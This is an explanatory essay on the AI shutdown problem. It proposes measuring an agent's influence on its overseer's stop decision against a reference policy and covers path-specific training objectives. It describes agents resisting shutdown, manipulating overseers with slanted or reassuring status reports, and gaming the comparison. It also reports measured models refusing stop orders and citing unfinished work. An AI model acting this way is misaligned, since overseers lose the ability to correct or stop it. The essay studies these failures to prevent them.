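# Using a reference policy to judge whether an AI interferes with its own shutdown

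## Why a ban on interfering with shutdown needs a standard of comparison

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI agent that does useful work, stops when people decide to stop it, and leaves that decision to them. An agent here is a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a program that writes and runs code for hours without help. The overseer is the person or group entitled to make the shutdown decision, which is whether and when to stop the agent.

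One approach to the problem is a non-interference constraint, which forbids the agent from improperly changing the shutdown decision or blocking its execution. Almost anything an agent does affects whether its overseer will want to stop it, so defining "improperly" requires some account of what the overseer would otherwise have decided. One way to supply that account is a reference policy. Designers pick a second system, real or hypothetical, and count as interference only the difference between the agent's effect on the shutdown decision and the effect the second system would have had.

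### Why an agent may gain from staying on

An agent that is still running can usually do more for its goal than one that is not. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which the philosopher Elliott Thornley quotes in *The shutdown problem* (2024). The formal version of the problem goes back to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which models an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, then acts again.

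An invented example shows how the argument works. A coding agent works overnight on a company's payment software. Before it finishes, an engineer reads its status report and decides whether to stop it. Finishing the job is worth 10 points to the agent. It can write a plain report or spend effort on a slanted one, which lowers the value of the finished job to 9.5 points. The agent's best choice depends on how many points it gets for being shut down.

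| Report | Chance the engineer stops the agent | Expected points if shutdown is worth 0 | If shutdown is worth 10 | If shutdown is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 7.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Reassuring | 10% | 8.55 | 9.55 | 10.55 |
| Alarming | 80% | 1.9 | 9.9 | 17.9 |

The agent does best by soothing the engineer when shutdown is worth nothing, and by frightening the engineer into stopping it when shutdown is worth 20 points. Soares and colleagues proved that both results hold in general. The agent will choose an action that lowers the chance of shutdown, compared with a "default" action, whenever the drop in that chance, multiplied by the difference in value between finishing and being off, exceeds the value it expects to lose by taking the action. So if the value of shutdown is low enough, the agent will manipulate the engineer to avoid it. By a symmetrical argument, if the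 value is high enough, the agent will seek its own shutdown.

The middle column suggests fixing this by giving the agent exactly the same reward for stopping as for continuing. Soares and colleagues examined a general form of this idea, utility indifference, and found that it has other problems. An indifferent agent will not give up even a tiny amount of reward to make sure that the programs it creates also obey a stop command. It can also gain by arranging for someone to press the button whenever things go badly for it.

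How strongly this pull affects real systems is disputed. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them, since they may include respecting what people want. This is a fair objection to the abstract argument, and it makes measured behaviour more important. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded coding sessions and gave seven current models a tool for checking that each request came from the trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on the second set, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. The models' responses commonly gave unfinished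 work as a reason for not stopping. Kimi K3, for example, responded to a stop order about its computing budget with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

### Why obeying a stop order is not enough

A model could score perfectly on that test and still keep its overseer from shutting it down. Biyani and colleagues point out that their method begins when the stop request arrives. An agent that had talked its operator out of ever sending one would count as fully compliant.

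Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish the two ways of escaping shutdown with the example of a chatbot trained with rewards for the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot might disobey the user by opening a new window after being told to stop, or it might steer the conversation so that the user never wants to leave. Control over the system therefore requires that it follow the instruction to stop and that it not inappropriately influence the decision to give one. They add that an agent can also avoid shutdown without persuading anyone, by making itself so indispensable that a well-informed person would choose not to stop it. The coding agent could do this by leaving the payment system half converted to a new database when the engineer usually checks in.

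Soares and colleagues had already built both halves into their requirements. They asked for a design that meets at least five conditions:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It creates other agents, including successors, only so far as they too obey shutdown commands.
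5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

Thornley uses a shorter set of two shutdown conditions: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and it does not try to prevent or cause the button press. He adds that the agent should otherwise pursue its goals competently, since an agent that does nothing would meet both conditions. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, arguing that an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one. All three versions keep the ban on preventing the request, but it is hard to say what that ban forbids.

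### Why "no influence" cannot be the rule

A ban on interfering with shutdown cannot simply forbid the coding agent to influence the engineer's decision, because none of the agent's options counts as "no influence". The engineer decides after reading the agent's report, and every report the agent could write leads to some chance of being stopped. In the example, that chance is 30% with the plain report, 10% with the reassuring one and 80% with the alarming one. If the agent writes nothing, the engineer may suppose that it has crashed and stop it 60% of the time.

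Requiring an agent to be truthful rules out some reports but still leaves it a choice among others. Suppose that 212 tests pass and three fail, and that the three concern refunds. A report can truthfully open with either the passes or the failures, but the two openings will affect the engineer's mood differently. The agent's work also influences the engineer, who has less reason to stop an agent that repairs the refund code well. Soares and colleagues noticed that their own formal description of manipulation includes this kind of influence. For example, an agent may win its programmers' confidence by working harder to keep its sub-programs controllable. This fits their description because it lowers the chance of shutdown while making the agent do its task somewhat less well, even though people wouldn't ordinarily call it manipulation.

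The formal models avoid this problem by assuming a neutral option. Thornley gives his agent three actions, Leave, Prevent and Cause. Under Leave, the humans keep total control of the button and press it with some probability *g*. Prevent lowers that probability, and Cause raises it. Soares and colleagues likewise compare their manipulative action with the default one. This is enough to prove theorems about incentives, but anyone building the coding agent has to decide which report counts as Leave, and the models provide no way to do that.

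The ban needs a baseline, the hypothetical course of events against which someone measures the agent's effect. A baseline gives "influence" a definite size and direction, and both depend on which baseline is chosen. The plain report lowers the chance of shutdown by 30 percentage points compared with silence, so it looks like interference if silence is the baseline. If the plain report is itself the baseline, it has no effect, and staying silent raises the chance that the engineer stops the agent by 30 percentage points.

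### Why doing nothing can be a poor default

AI safety researchers first used baselines in work on side effects, the incidental damage an agent does while pursuing its goal. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) considers penalising any change from the agent's starting state, but notes that the agent would then resist all other sources of change too, including other people's actions. The penalty avoids this problem if it instead compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive.

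The choice of baseline can decide whether an agent interferes with its own shutdown. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal square, and the episode ended early unless the agent disabled its off-switch within two steps. The agent incurred a penalty for changing its own ability to pursue a set of other, randomly chosen goals. When the penalty measured change from the starting state, the agent disabled the switch at ordinary penalty strengths. Two otherwise identical versions that measured change against inaction left the switch alone. Comparing with inaction was not always enough, however. An agent still disabled the switch when the comparison covered only a single step, or when the penalty counted only losses of ability, since avoiding shutdown is a gain. Alexander Turner later explained the intuition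 using a closely related baseline, the current state. If the standard is an agent that is running and able to avoid shutdown, then letting itself be shut down counts as an enormous change. A grid world with one switch is very different from an engineer reading a report, but it shows that a badly chosen baseline can produce the behaviour the penalty was meant to stop.

Inaction is also a problematic standard of comparison. Amodei and colleagues noted that suddenly ceasing to act is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably lead to a crash, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

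The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes a subtler case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to drive along a straight road from A to B, with a red light and a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. Once it accelerates, it keeps its speed unless it does something. Suppose the penalty is based on comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment. The car then incurs a penalty when it accelerates, because a collision now lies ahead, whether or not the collision ever happens. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means driving through the light and hitting the pedestrian, so the car incurs no further penalty for the collision. Braking departs from that default and would probably incur a penalty.

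The coding agent can get into the same position. Suppose early in the night it sets up a script that e-mails the engineer "all systems normal" every hour, and at three in the morning the refund tests begin to fail. If the agent does nothing, the reassuring messages keep going out. Correcting them would make a shutdown more likely than the default of doing nothing, so a constraint that forbids shifting the shutdown decision in either direction would count the correction as interference.

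A different baseline helps in the driving example. If the comparison is with a car that never set off, the collision counts in full and the agent has reason to brake. Similar baselines work poorly for shutdown. If nobody had launched the coding agent, the engineer would have had no report to read and nothing to stop, so there would be no shutdown decision to compare with. If the agent had started and then sat idle all night, the engineer would probably have stopped it for being useless, so ordinary competent work would look like an attempt to avoid shutdown.

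Even so, inaction remains a common standard of comparison. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi proposes an agent with five ranked objectives, including truthfulness and keeping the off-switch usable, and measures its wider impact against a symbolic action that does nothing. The one-step version of his model assumes that inaction leaves the world unchanged. That assumption fails for a moving car or an agent with a script already running, because the car keeps moving and the script keeps running when the agent does nothing.

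### Replacing inaction with a reference policy

If doing nothing is the wrong default, designers can compare the agent with a policy that acts sensibly. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; "always do nothing" is one example. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the null action with a policy that designers know to be safe, though not especially good at the task, and improving on it. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner similarly suggested training a "dumber" inaction policy and comparing the agent with it at every step, which would help encode "what should happen normally". Krakovna, however, holds that a baseline describes what happens by default and not what should happen. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) took their default from a "trustworthy policy" and called the result a policy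 baseline. Their method gives an agent no credit for gains it makes through its effects on sensitive things such as users' preferences.

A reference policy is the designated policy whose behaviour supplies the baseline. It is usually a base model, which is a language model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant or agent; an earlier system that the overseers have used and come to trust; or a scripted controller, which is a fixed program with handwritten rules. For the coding agent, these might be the raw language model underneath it, last year's version of the agent, and a short script that fills in a template with the number of tests passed, the number failed and the files changed. If the script is the reference, the baseline is the engineer's likely decision after reading the filled-in template, and the agent is judged only by how far its own conduct moves the decision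 from that baseline.

Keeping a new agent close to a familiar policy is a popular idea in AI training generally. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes the idea's appeal, but also points out that the familiar policy may only approximate the one people actually trust. No published experiment appears to have used a reference policy to constrain how an agent affects its own shutdown, so the arguments for and against doing so have to rely on formal results and on experiments with related problems.

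Replacing inaction with a reference policy as the standard of comparison moves the difficulty to the reference itself. The template script may lull the engineer, for instance by listing three failing refund tests in the same grey type as everything else, and the comparison will treat that effect as normal. If designers pick the script because its influence on the engineer seems proper to them, they are using a judgement of proper influence to define proper influence, and it is unclear whether this circularity does any harm. An agent that gains from staying on also gains from any way of staying on that the comparison misses, which raises the question of whether it could game the reference.

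## How to measure interference relative to a reference policy

Designers who use a reference policy as the standard need to put a number on how far the agent departs from it. Added influence is the probability that the overseer stops the agent, minus the probability that the same overseer would have stopped the reference policy in the same situation:

added influence = P(stop | agent) − P(stop | reference)

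Suppose the engineer would stop the coding agent 10% of the time after reading its report, and 30% of the time after reading the script's filled-in template. The added influence is −20 percentage points. A negative number means the agent makes its own shutdown less likely than the reference would have. A non-interference constraint sets a tolerance, the largest added influence it allows.

The formula covers the overseer's decision but not whether the agent obeys it. Obedience has an absolute standard, so it needs no reference policy. In Carey and Everitt's formal model, the standard is that if someone sends a stop request, the system and any programs it has created shut down with probability 1, even in situations where the agent would normally have prevented the request.

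### Keeping the situation and the overseer the same

What counts as "the same situation" depends on when the comparison starts. If it starts at the beginning of the night, the agent does the work in one set of runs and the reference does it in the other. The added influence then includes the effects of everything the agent does, and an agent that repairs the refund code well will get a large negative score because the engineer has less reason to stop it. If the comparison starts when the report is due, with the same code and the same failing tests in both sets, earlier good work no longer counts against the agent. But the comparison also misses anything improper the agent did earlier, such as making itself hard to replace. Designers could run the comparison from several starting points and see which ones show a gap between the agent and the reference.

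Biyani and colleagues offer a practical way to hold the situation fixed. They cut their recorded sessions at sampled points and gave every model the same history up to the cut, whichever model had produced it. An experimenter could cut a session just before the report is due, have the agent and the reference policy each write it, and show the reports to engineers.

Keeping the overseer the same is harder. An engineer who has already read one report about a flaw can't judge a second report on the same flaw as if it were the first, so the experimenter would have to assign reports to engineers at random and compare averages across similar people.

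The probability of shutdown also needs a deadline, since the shutdown decision includes when to stop the agent. If the faulty refund code goes live at six in the morning, an agent that gets the engineer to wait until nine has gained three hours. Counting how many engineers had stopped the agent by noon would not reveal this delay.

### One-sided and two-sided comparison

In Thornley's model of the shutdown button, humans press it with probability *g* if the agent leaves it alone. With a reference policy, *g* is the probability that the overseer would stop the reference. Designers must decide whether to penalise departures from *g* in both directions. A two-sided comparison penalises the absolute size of the added influence, while a one-sided comparison penalises added influence only when it is negative, meaning that the agent makes shutdown less likely.

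Thornley's conditions and those in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) are two-sided because they require an agent neither to block its shutdown nor to force it. Thorstad's version is one-sided, since it lets an agent heading for catastrophe encourage a shutdown request.

The same reasoning applies to much smaller failures. Suppose the template script lists the failing refund tests in grey type, and engineers stop it 30% of the time. The agent reports the failing tests in its first sentence, and engineers stop it 60% of the time. A two-sided comparison would penalise the agent for 30 percentage points of added influence even though its report is better, while a one-sided comparison would not penalise it.

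A penalty that Nayebi uses has a similar drawback. One of his agent's objectives penalises the absolute change in the predicted chance that its off-switch works, compared with doing nothing. It therefore penalises repairing a broken switch as much as doing the same amount of damage, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted agents to tend to repair such safety measures. A reference policy could help, because if the reference would also have repaired the switch, the repair would not depart from it.

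The main argument for the two-sided version is that a one-sided constraint lets the agent frighten the engineer into stopping it, as an agent with a high enough reward for shutdown would. Tests of obedience also show that measuring failures in only one direction can be misleading. Biyani and colleagues ran some trials in which models could not check who had sent a stop request. On one set of software tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of genuine requests, compared with 23.0% for Fable 5. But when the experimenters planted fake requests in files the models were reading, Gemini stopped for 26 out of 32, and Fable 5 stopped for one.

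Whether a one-sided or two-sided comparison is better probably depends on how much harm an unnecessary shutdown does. Stopping a coding agent overnight wastes a few hours of work, so a one-sided comparison seems reasonable, especially if the reference tends to under-report problems. Carey and Everitt point out that switching off a system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. A two-sided comparison makes more sense in that case. Designers can also set a different tolerance for each direction, for example 2 points towards less shutdown and 15 towards more.

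### Estimating the gap from test runs

Suppose experimenters plant a serious flaw in the payment code, then run the reference policy and the agent 100 times each. The engineer stops the reference policy 30 times and the agent 12 times, so the estimated added influence is −18 percentage points.

Some of that gap could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.12 × 0.88/100), or about 5.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 29 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the agent fails. With a tolerance of 10 points, the result is unclear because the true gap could be on either side of the limit.

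Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 485 runs with each policy. If both policies had stop rates near 30%, a margin of 2 points would take about 4,000 runs each. A person has to read a report and make a decision in each run, so checking a very small tolerance directly would take a lot of people's time.

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If ten engineers each judged ten runs, one unusually trusting engineer could shift the result by several points, and the true margin of error would be wider. Biyani and colleagues had a similar problem because their trials included many stop requests for each task. They computed their intervals by resampling whole tasks, keeping all of a task's responses together. Experimenters could resample engineers in the same way, keeping each engineer's runs together.

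### Why equal totals can hide interference

The 100 runs above all contained a serious flaw. Now add 100 runs with each policy in which the code is sound:

| Policy | Stops in 100 flawed runs | Stops in 100 sound runs | Total stops in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Agent | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Added influence | −18 points | +18 points | 0 |

The engineer stops each policy 40 times in 200 runs, so comparing totals shows no added influence, even though the agent has badly damaged the engineer's judgement. With the reference, 30 of the 40 stops are in flawed runs, compared with only 12 with the agent, where the engineer is more likely to stop a sound run than a flawed one. An agent could produce this pattern by writing confident reports when something is wrong and worried ones when everything is fine.

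To catch this, designers have to compare the policies separately in each kind of situation and combine the penalties without letting opposite signs cancel. A two-sided comparison then gives an average penalty of 18 points. A one-sided comparison gives 18 points for the flawed runs and 0 for the sound ones, which averages to 9.

A pooled failure rate can also be much lower than the rate for one type of stop request. Using recorded sessions with real developers, Biyani and colleagues found that Kimi K3 failed to comply with 1.8% of stop requests overall, but with 7.4% of those that cited a production incident. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 6.1% overall, but with 18.2% of plain orders to stop.

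Dividing the runs into flawed and sound may still be too coarse. An agent could play down the refund failures and exaggerate a misspelt label, and both cases would count as flawed. Finer groups would catch this, but each would contain fewer runs, which widens the margins of error. If every situation were unique, designers would have no repeated cases to count and would need a model that predicts the overseer's decision.

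Someone also has to know which runs are flawed. This is easy in a test where the experimenters planted the flaw, but often impossible in real use. Carey and Everitt use a condition called vigilance, which doesn't need a reference policy. A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given the information they have, they should expect a worse outcome from letting the system continue than from stopping it. Applying this condition requires knowing what the human values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that anyone with a full account of those values could build an agent to pursue them directly, which would make instructions much less useful. Comparing against a reference policy requires only a way to sort the test runs and count the stops.

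### Limiting the effect or removing the incentive

A tolerance limits how much the agent may influence the shutdown decision, but it doesn't change what the agent gains by influencing it. Under a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an agent that gains by staying on still has reason to use the whole allowance and to look for kinds of influence that the test doesn't measure. Another approach is to train the agent so that it gains nothing by changing the decision.

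*Agent Incentives* (2021) formally defines the incentive that has to be removed. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over something if it can affect that thing and doing so is a means to getting more reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), by Carey, Langlois and colleagues, illustrates an earlier version of the idea with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has no incentive to control illness, which also affects attendance, because the lecturer can't do anything about it.

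The test for such an incentive uses a diagram whose arrows show what influences what. The incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the thing in question, to the agent's reward, so breaking that chain removes the incentive. For the coding agent, the chain runs from its report to the engineer's decision, and then to whether the agent finishes the job and gets its points.

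Researchers have found several ways to break chains like this. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that judges each action by its immediate reward and an approval score, ignoring later outcomes. The paper proves that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent (one trained by trial and error to maximise total reward) has an incentive to control all of them. At midnight, such a coding agent would gain nothing from affecting the engineer's decision at dawn, but it could still gain by winning approval at midnight.

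### Scoring the agent as if the reference had acted

Farquhar and colleagues use a reference policy to break the chain. They call their method a path-specific objective because it gives the agent credit for the effects of its actions along some causal paths but not others. Applied to shutdown, it works like this:

1. Designers mark the shutdown decision as "delicate". Farquhar and colleagues use this word for any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs.
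2. They predict how the decision would turn out if the reference policy acted from this point on. For the template script, the engineer would stop it 30% of the time.
3. They calculate the reward that the agent's own action would bring if the engineer's decision were the one predicted in step 2. Everything else, such as the state of the code, follows from what the agent really does.
4. They train the agent to choose the action with the highest score on this calculation.

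The substitution happens only in the scoring. The real engineer still reads the agent's real report and decides freely.

In the earlier example, finishing the job is worth 10 points after a plain report and 9.5 after a slanted one. The score now uses a 30% chance of shutdown for all three reports.

| Report | Ordinary score if shutdown is worth 0 | New score if shutdown is worth 0 | If shutdown is worth 10 | If shutdown is worth 20 |
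|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Reassuring | 8.55 | 6.65 | 9.65 | 12.65 |
| Alarming | 1.9 | 6.65 | 9.65 | 12.65 |

The plain report now scores 0.35 points higher than the next-best option, whatever value the agent places on shutdown. Slanting the report takes some effort and no longer raises the agent's score. Designers also don't have to balance the rewards for stopping and continuing, because soothing or frightening the engineer doesn't change the probability used in the score.

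### Choosing what to substitute

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to fill in the delicate part of the world, and compare them with ordinary training.

| Option | What goes into the score | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted reference policy | The engineer's predicted decision after reading the template |
| State baseline | What a general rule predicts from the current state | The rate at which engineers have stopped similar jobs in the past |
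| Fixed state | The current value, held constant | Nobody has asked for a stop, so nobody will |
| Ordinary training | What happens under the agent's own policy | The engineer's decision after reading the agent's report |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled option, provided designers can simulate the whole system well enough to say what would have happened. The next two options are fallbacks for when designers can't do that. Ordinary training leaves the incentive to interfere with shutdown in place.

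The fixed state looks like a poor choice for shutdown. The coding agent would plan as though nobody would ever stop it, so it would have no reason to prepare for a stop. Carey and Everitt trace utility indifference's problem with disobedient sub-programs to the same cause, which is that the agent plans its early actions as if no stop request can come.

Whichever option designers choose, the substituted value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose they fill in the template from a test log that the agent can edit, then predict the engineer's response to the completed template. The agent could delete failures from the log to make the predicted engineer more relaxed and raise its score, so the incentive would return. Farquhar and colleagues add that the value must not depend on the agent's current policy either, because otherwise the standard proofs that training will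 converge no longer apply.

### What the agent does when the incentive is gone

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can get past only by pushing the person into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

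An ordinary agent pushes the person aside, takes the short way and gets 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person always stayed put and blocked the short way, so it takes the long way and gets 1. To show which behaviour was better, the researchers also scored both agents with an 11-point penalty for pushing, which gives the ordinary agent −1 and leaves the path-specific agent at 1. Designers could have used this penalty from the start in such a simple world, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

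The researchers then gave the path-specific agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short way, since the path was clear. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the barging penalty included.

This adaptability is useful in many settings but worrying for shutdown. Suppose the coding agent writes a clumsy report that accidentally leaves the engineer less concerned than they should be. The agent has no incentive to cause or correct this mistake, so it keeps working. Carey and Everitt make a related criticism of causal indifference, an earlier proposal that they treat as a special case of the path-specific objective. Causal indifference trains an agent to do well whether or not a stop request arrives, while ignoring the agent's own effect on whether one arrives. The agent prepares properly for a stop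 request but has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

### Influence as a side effect

An agent with no incentive to change the shutdown decision can still change it a great deal. In the running example, the plain report scores highest because slanted reports take more effort. Suppose instead that the reassuring report is quicker to write, so the finished job is worth 10.2 points. Its score is 0.7 × 10.2 = 7.14, compared with 7.0 for the plain report. The agent will write the reassuring report to save time, and the engineer's chance of stopping it will fall from 30% to 10%. The added influence is −20 percentage points, the same as if the agent had intended to reassure the engineer.

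Carey and Everitt construct a formal case of this kind. The human wants the agent shut down half the time, and the agent can manipulate them into not asking. Manipulation also earns the agent a small reward unrelated to the request. A causally indifferent agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The human's expected outcome is −1/4, worse than the 0 they would get by shutting the agent down at once.

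Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to do harm. They describe proving stability as an open challenge, and in their simulation of a content recommender, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Stability seems hard to establish for an engineer who relies on a single status report in the middle of the night.

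A side effect can also be impossible to distinguish from manipulation in the data. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, give the example of a mobile game that matches a new player against a stronger one with an expensive mace. The new player loses, decides that the mace is better than a sword, and buys a mace. Suppose designers train the matching algorithm to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. Watching the mace in action also teaches the player how to use one, so opinion and skill always change together in the algorithm's data, and it is impossible to tell from that data which of them leads to the purchase. If skill is the cause in the algorithm's model, holding the opinion fixed doesn't change the predicted purchases, and the algorithm keeps promoting the mace.

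The coding agent could have the same problem. A reassured engineer may leave it running and also grant it access to more servers. If designers mark only the shutdown decision as delicate, the agent still gains by reassuring the engineer, because the extra access helps it do its job. They could also mark the engineer's confidence as delicate, and then whatever else changes with it. But the more they mark as delicate, the less able the agent is to pursue its goal, as a commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post observed.

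The researchers who developed the control-incentive concept replied to the post, agreeing that removing the incentive to control something doesn't protect it from influence. By then they had added "instrumental" to the concept's name to distinguish control as a means to an end from control as a side effect.

### Why experiments cannot settle the agent's score

An evaluator can estimate added influence by running the agent and the reference policy and comparing how often each is stopped. The path-specific score is harder to obtain. Farquhar and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, no experiment can identify effects that extend beyond a single time step.

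For example, the coding agent changes the refund code early in the night. The score should include the new code's direct effect on the agent's reward, since better code earns more reward, but leave out its effect on whether the engineer stops the agent. The calculation therefore needs the code as the agent left it to work out the reward, and the code as the reference policy would have left it to work out whether the engineer stops the agent, but no real run can have both versions at once.

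In a simulator, designers can avoid this problem by running the night twice, once with each policy and with the same random events, and combining the results. The simulated engineer would have to react much like a real one. Outside a simulator, designers need assumptions about how the engineer would have reacted in situations that never occur together, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates will sometimes be inaccurate. Even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action. But it may train the agent to plan for an engineer who reacts differently from the real one, for instance one who almost never stops anything.

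Because of these problems, it makes sense to use the two methods together. Designers could train the agent with a path-specific objective, so that it has less to gain from influencing the engineer, and then measure its added influence in test runs to find the side effects that remain. The second step is useful because, as Carey and Everitt argue, a standard based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intent. It doesn't require assumptions about how the agent works or access to its internals.

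## Which policy to use as the reference

Designers need to choose a reference policy before they can measure added influence or train an agent with a path-specific objective based on a policy baseline. They could use a base model, last year's agent, the template script, a program that imitates a human engineer, or one of several hypothetical policies that researchers have used for related problems.

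### What a reference policy needs

A usable reference policy has to pass four tests:

1. Designers can run it, or simulate it, in the situations the agent faces.
2. They choose it beforehand, and it stays the same while the agent trains and works.
3. They know how it behaves.
4. It can do enough of the task for the comparison to mean something.

To be runnable, the reference policy must be able to start from any state the agent has reached. If the coding agent has left the payment system half converted to a new database, the reference must read the same files and write a report about them. Designers must also run it many times so that they can compare probabilities that average over chance events such as a server failure, as Lindner and colleagues suggest.

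If the reference changes, an agent can go from failing to passing, or the reverse, without changing itself. Suppose the reference is a model that another company hosts and updates, and engineers used to stop it 30% of the time but now stop it 20%. If they stop the agent 15% of the time, its added influence has gone from −15 percentage points to −5, so it now passes with a tolerance of 10 points. Designers can prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the reference and its settings. Deliberately replacing the reference, called re-basing, creates other problems.

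The comparison treats the reference policy's behaviour as normal, so it is important to know how that policy behaves. Lindner and colleagues write that a baseline should represent a safe policy, one under which the system does not harm its environment or itself. Someone has to check that the reference policy is safe in this sense by reading its rules, testing it or studying its record.

A numerical example illustrates the test of ability. Suppose the reference policy leaves the code broken, and the engineer stops it 95% of the time. If the engineer stops an honest agent 30% of the time and a manipulative agent 10% of the time, their added influence is −65 and −85 points, respectively. Both numbers mostly reflect the agents' ability to program. The 20-point gap between them is real, but to interpret it, designers would already need to know that 30% is a reasonable rate for a competent agent,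 and they wanted a reference policy to find that rate.

The reference needs less ability if the comparison starts when the report is due, because it then only has to describe the agent's work.

### Base models

A base model predicts how a text continues, so its behaviour depends on the prompt. If the prompt looks like the log of a careful engineer at a bank, the model will probably continue with a sober list of failures. If it looks like a message to a start-up's chat channel, the same failures may appear below a cheerful paragraph about progress. Suppose engineers would stop the model 40% of the time after the sober report and 15% of the time after the cheerful one. A new agent that they stop 25% of the time would then have an added influence of −15 percentage points relative to the model with the first prompt and +10 relative to the model with the second. A base model therefore defines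 a reference policy only once someone has chosen the prompt, the sampling method and the tools it can use.

Once designers have made those choices, a base model has some practical advantages. Developers normally have one already, because they trained the agent from it. Its weights stay the same, and it can produce some response to any situation that fits into a prompt. Developers can also calculate the probability it gives to any text, which makes it easy to measure how far the agent has moved away from it.

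A base model may also be neutral about shutdown, because nobody has trained it to finish tasks for a reward, but someone would have to measure its behaviour to find out. Its training text includes many stories about machines that don't want to be turned off.

A base model's ability is more doubtful. It may lose track of a long job, or invent test results because they are a plausible continuation of the report. It is therefore a better candidate for writing the report than for doing the whole night's work.

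### Earlier deployed systems

Last year's version of the coding agent has a track record. Suppose it worked for 400 nights and engineers stopped it on 48 of them, or 12%. Designers can read its old reports, check which of the 48 stops were justified and ask the engineers whether they ever felt misled. The engineers' reactions to it are also more predictable because they know how to read its reports.

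However, the record covers only the old agent's tasks. If it spent those nights tidying internal scripts, engineers had little reason to worry. They would probably be quicker to stop anything that touched customer payments, whichever agent wrote the report. Suppose they stop an honest new agent on 30% of payment nights. Comparing that with the old rate gives an added influence of +18 points, as if the new agent were provoking its own shutdown.

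Designers can solve this by running the old agent on the new tasks. The stop rate then comes from the new test runs, and the agent's record is only a reason to expect decent behaviour. If the old agent can't do the new tasks, it can be the reference only for the report.

A good record can be misleading because it contains only the problems that people noticed. An agent that was very good at reassuring engineers would have had few stops and few complaints. Designers should look for nights when something went wrong and nobody intervened, since evidence that an agent misled its overseers would appear there.

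### Scripted controllers

The template script is the easiest candidate to inspect. Designers can read every rule, and the same test log always produces the same report.

A template-based reference policy works badly in situations that its programmers didn't foresee. Suppose the program that runs the tests crashes. The template has a space for tests passed and a space for tests failed, but none for tests that never ran. The reference policy therefore reports "0 failed", and the engineer stops it only 5% of the time. An agent that reports the crash, and that the engineer stops 50% of the time, gets an added influence of +45 points. A two-sided comparison would penalise it heavily for reporting accurately. The programmers could add a rule that prints the raw log whenever the template doesn't fit, but a raw log is a poor standard for good reporting.

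Lindner and colleagues warn that designing a safe policy from expert knowledge can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They say that safe baselines are an open problem for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving, but regulators have written a reference policy for one narrow kind of driving.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

UN Regulation No. 157 sets the requirements for approving automated lane keeping systems, which take over the driving on certain motorway-like roads. It came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record lists 57 parties (United Nations, 2020).

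The regulation gives exact numbers for some requirements. At 50 km/h, for example, the minimum gap to the vehicle in front is 1.5 seconds, or 20.8 metres. In conditions that its specific rules don't cover, the system must minimise the risks at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could (text reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria).

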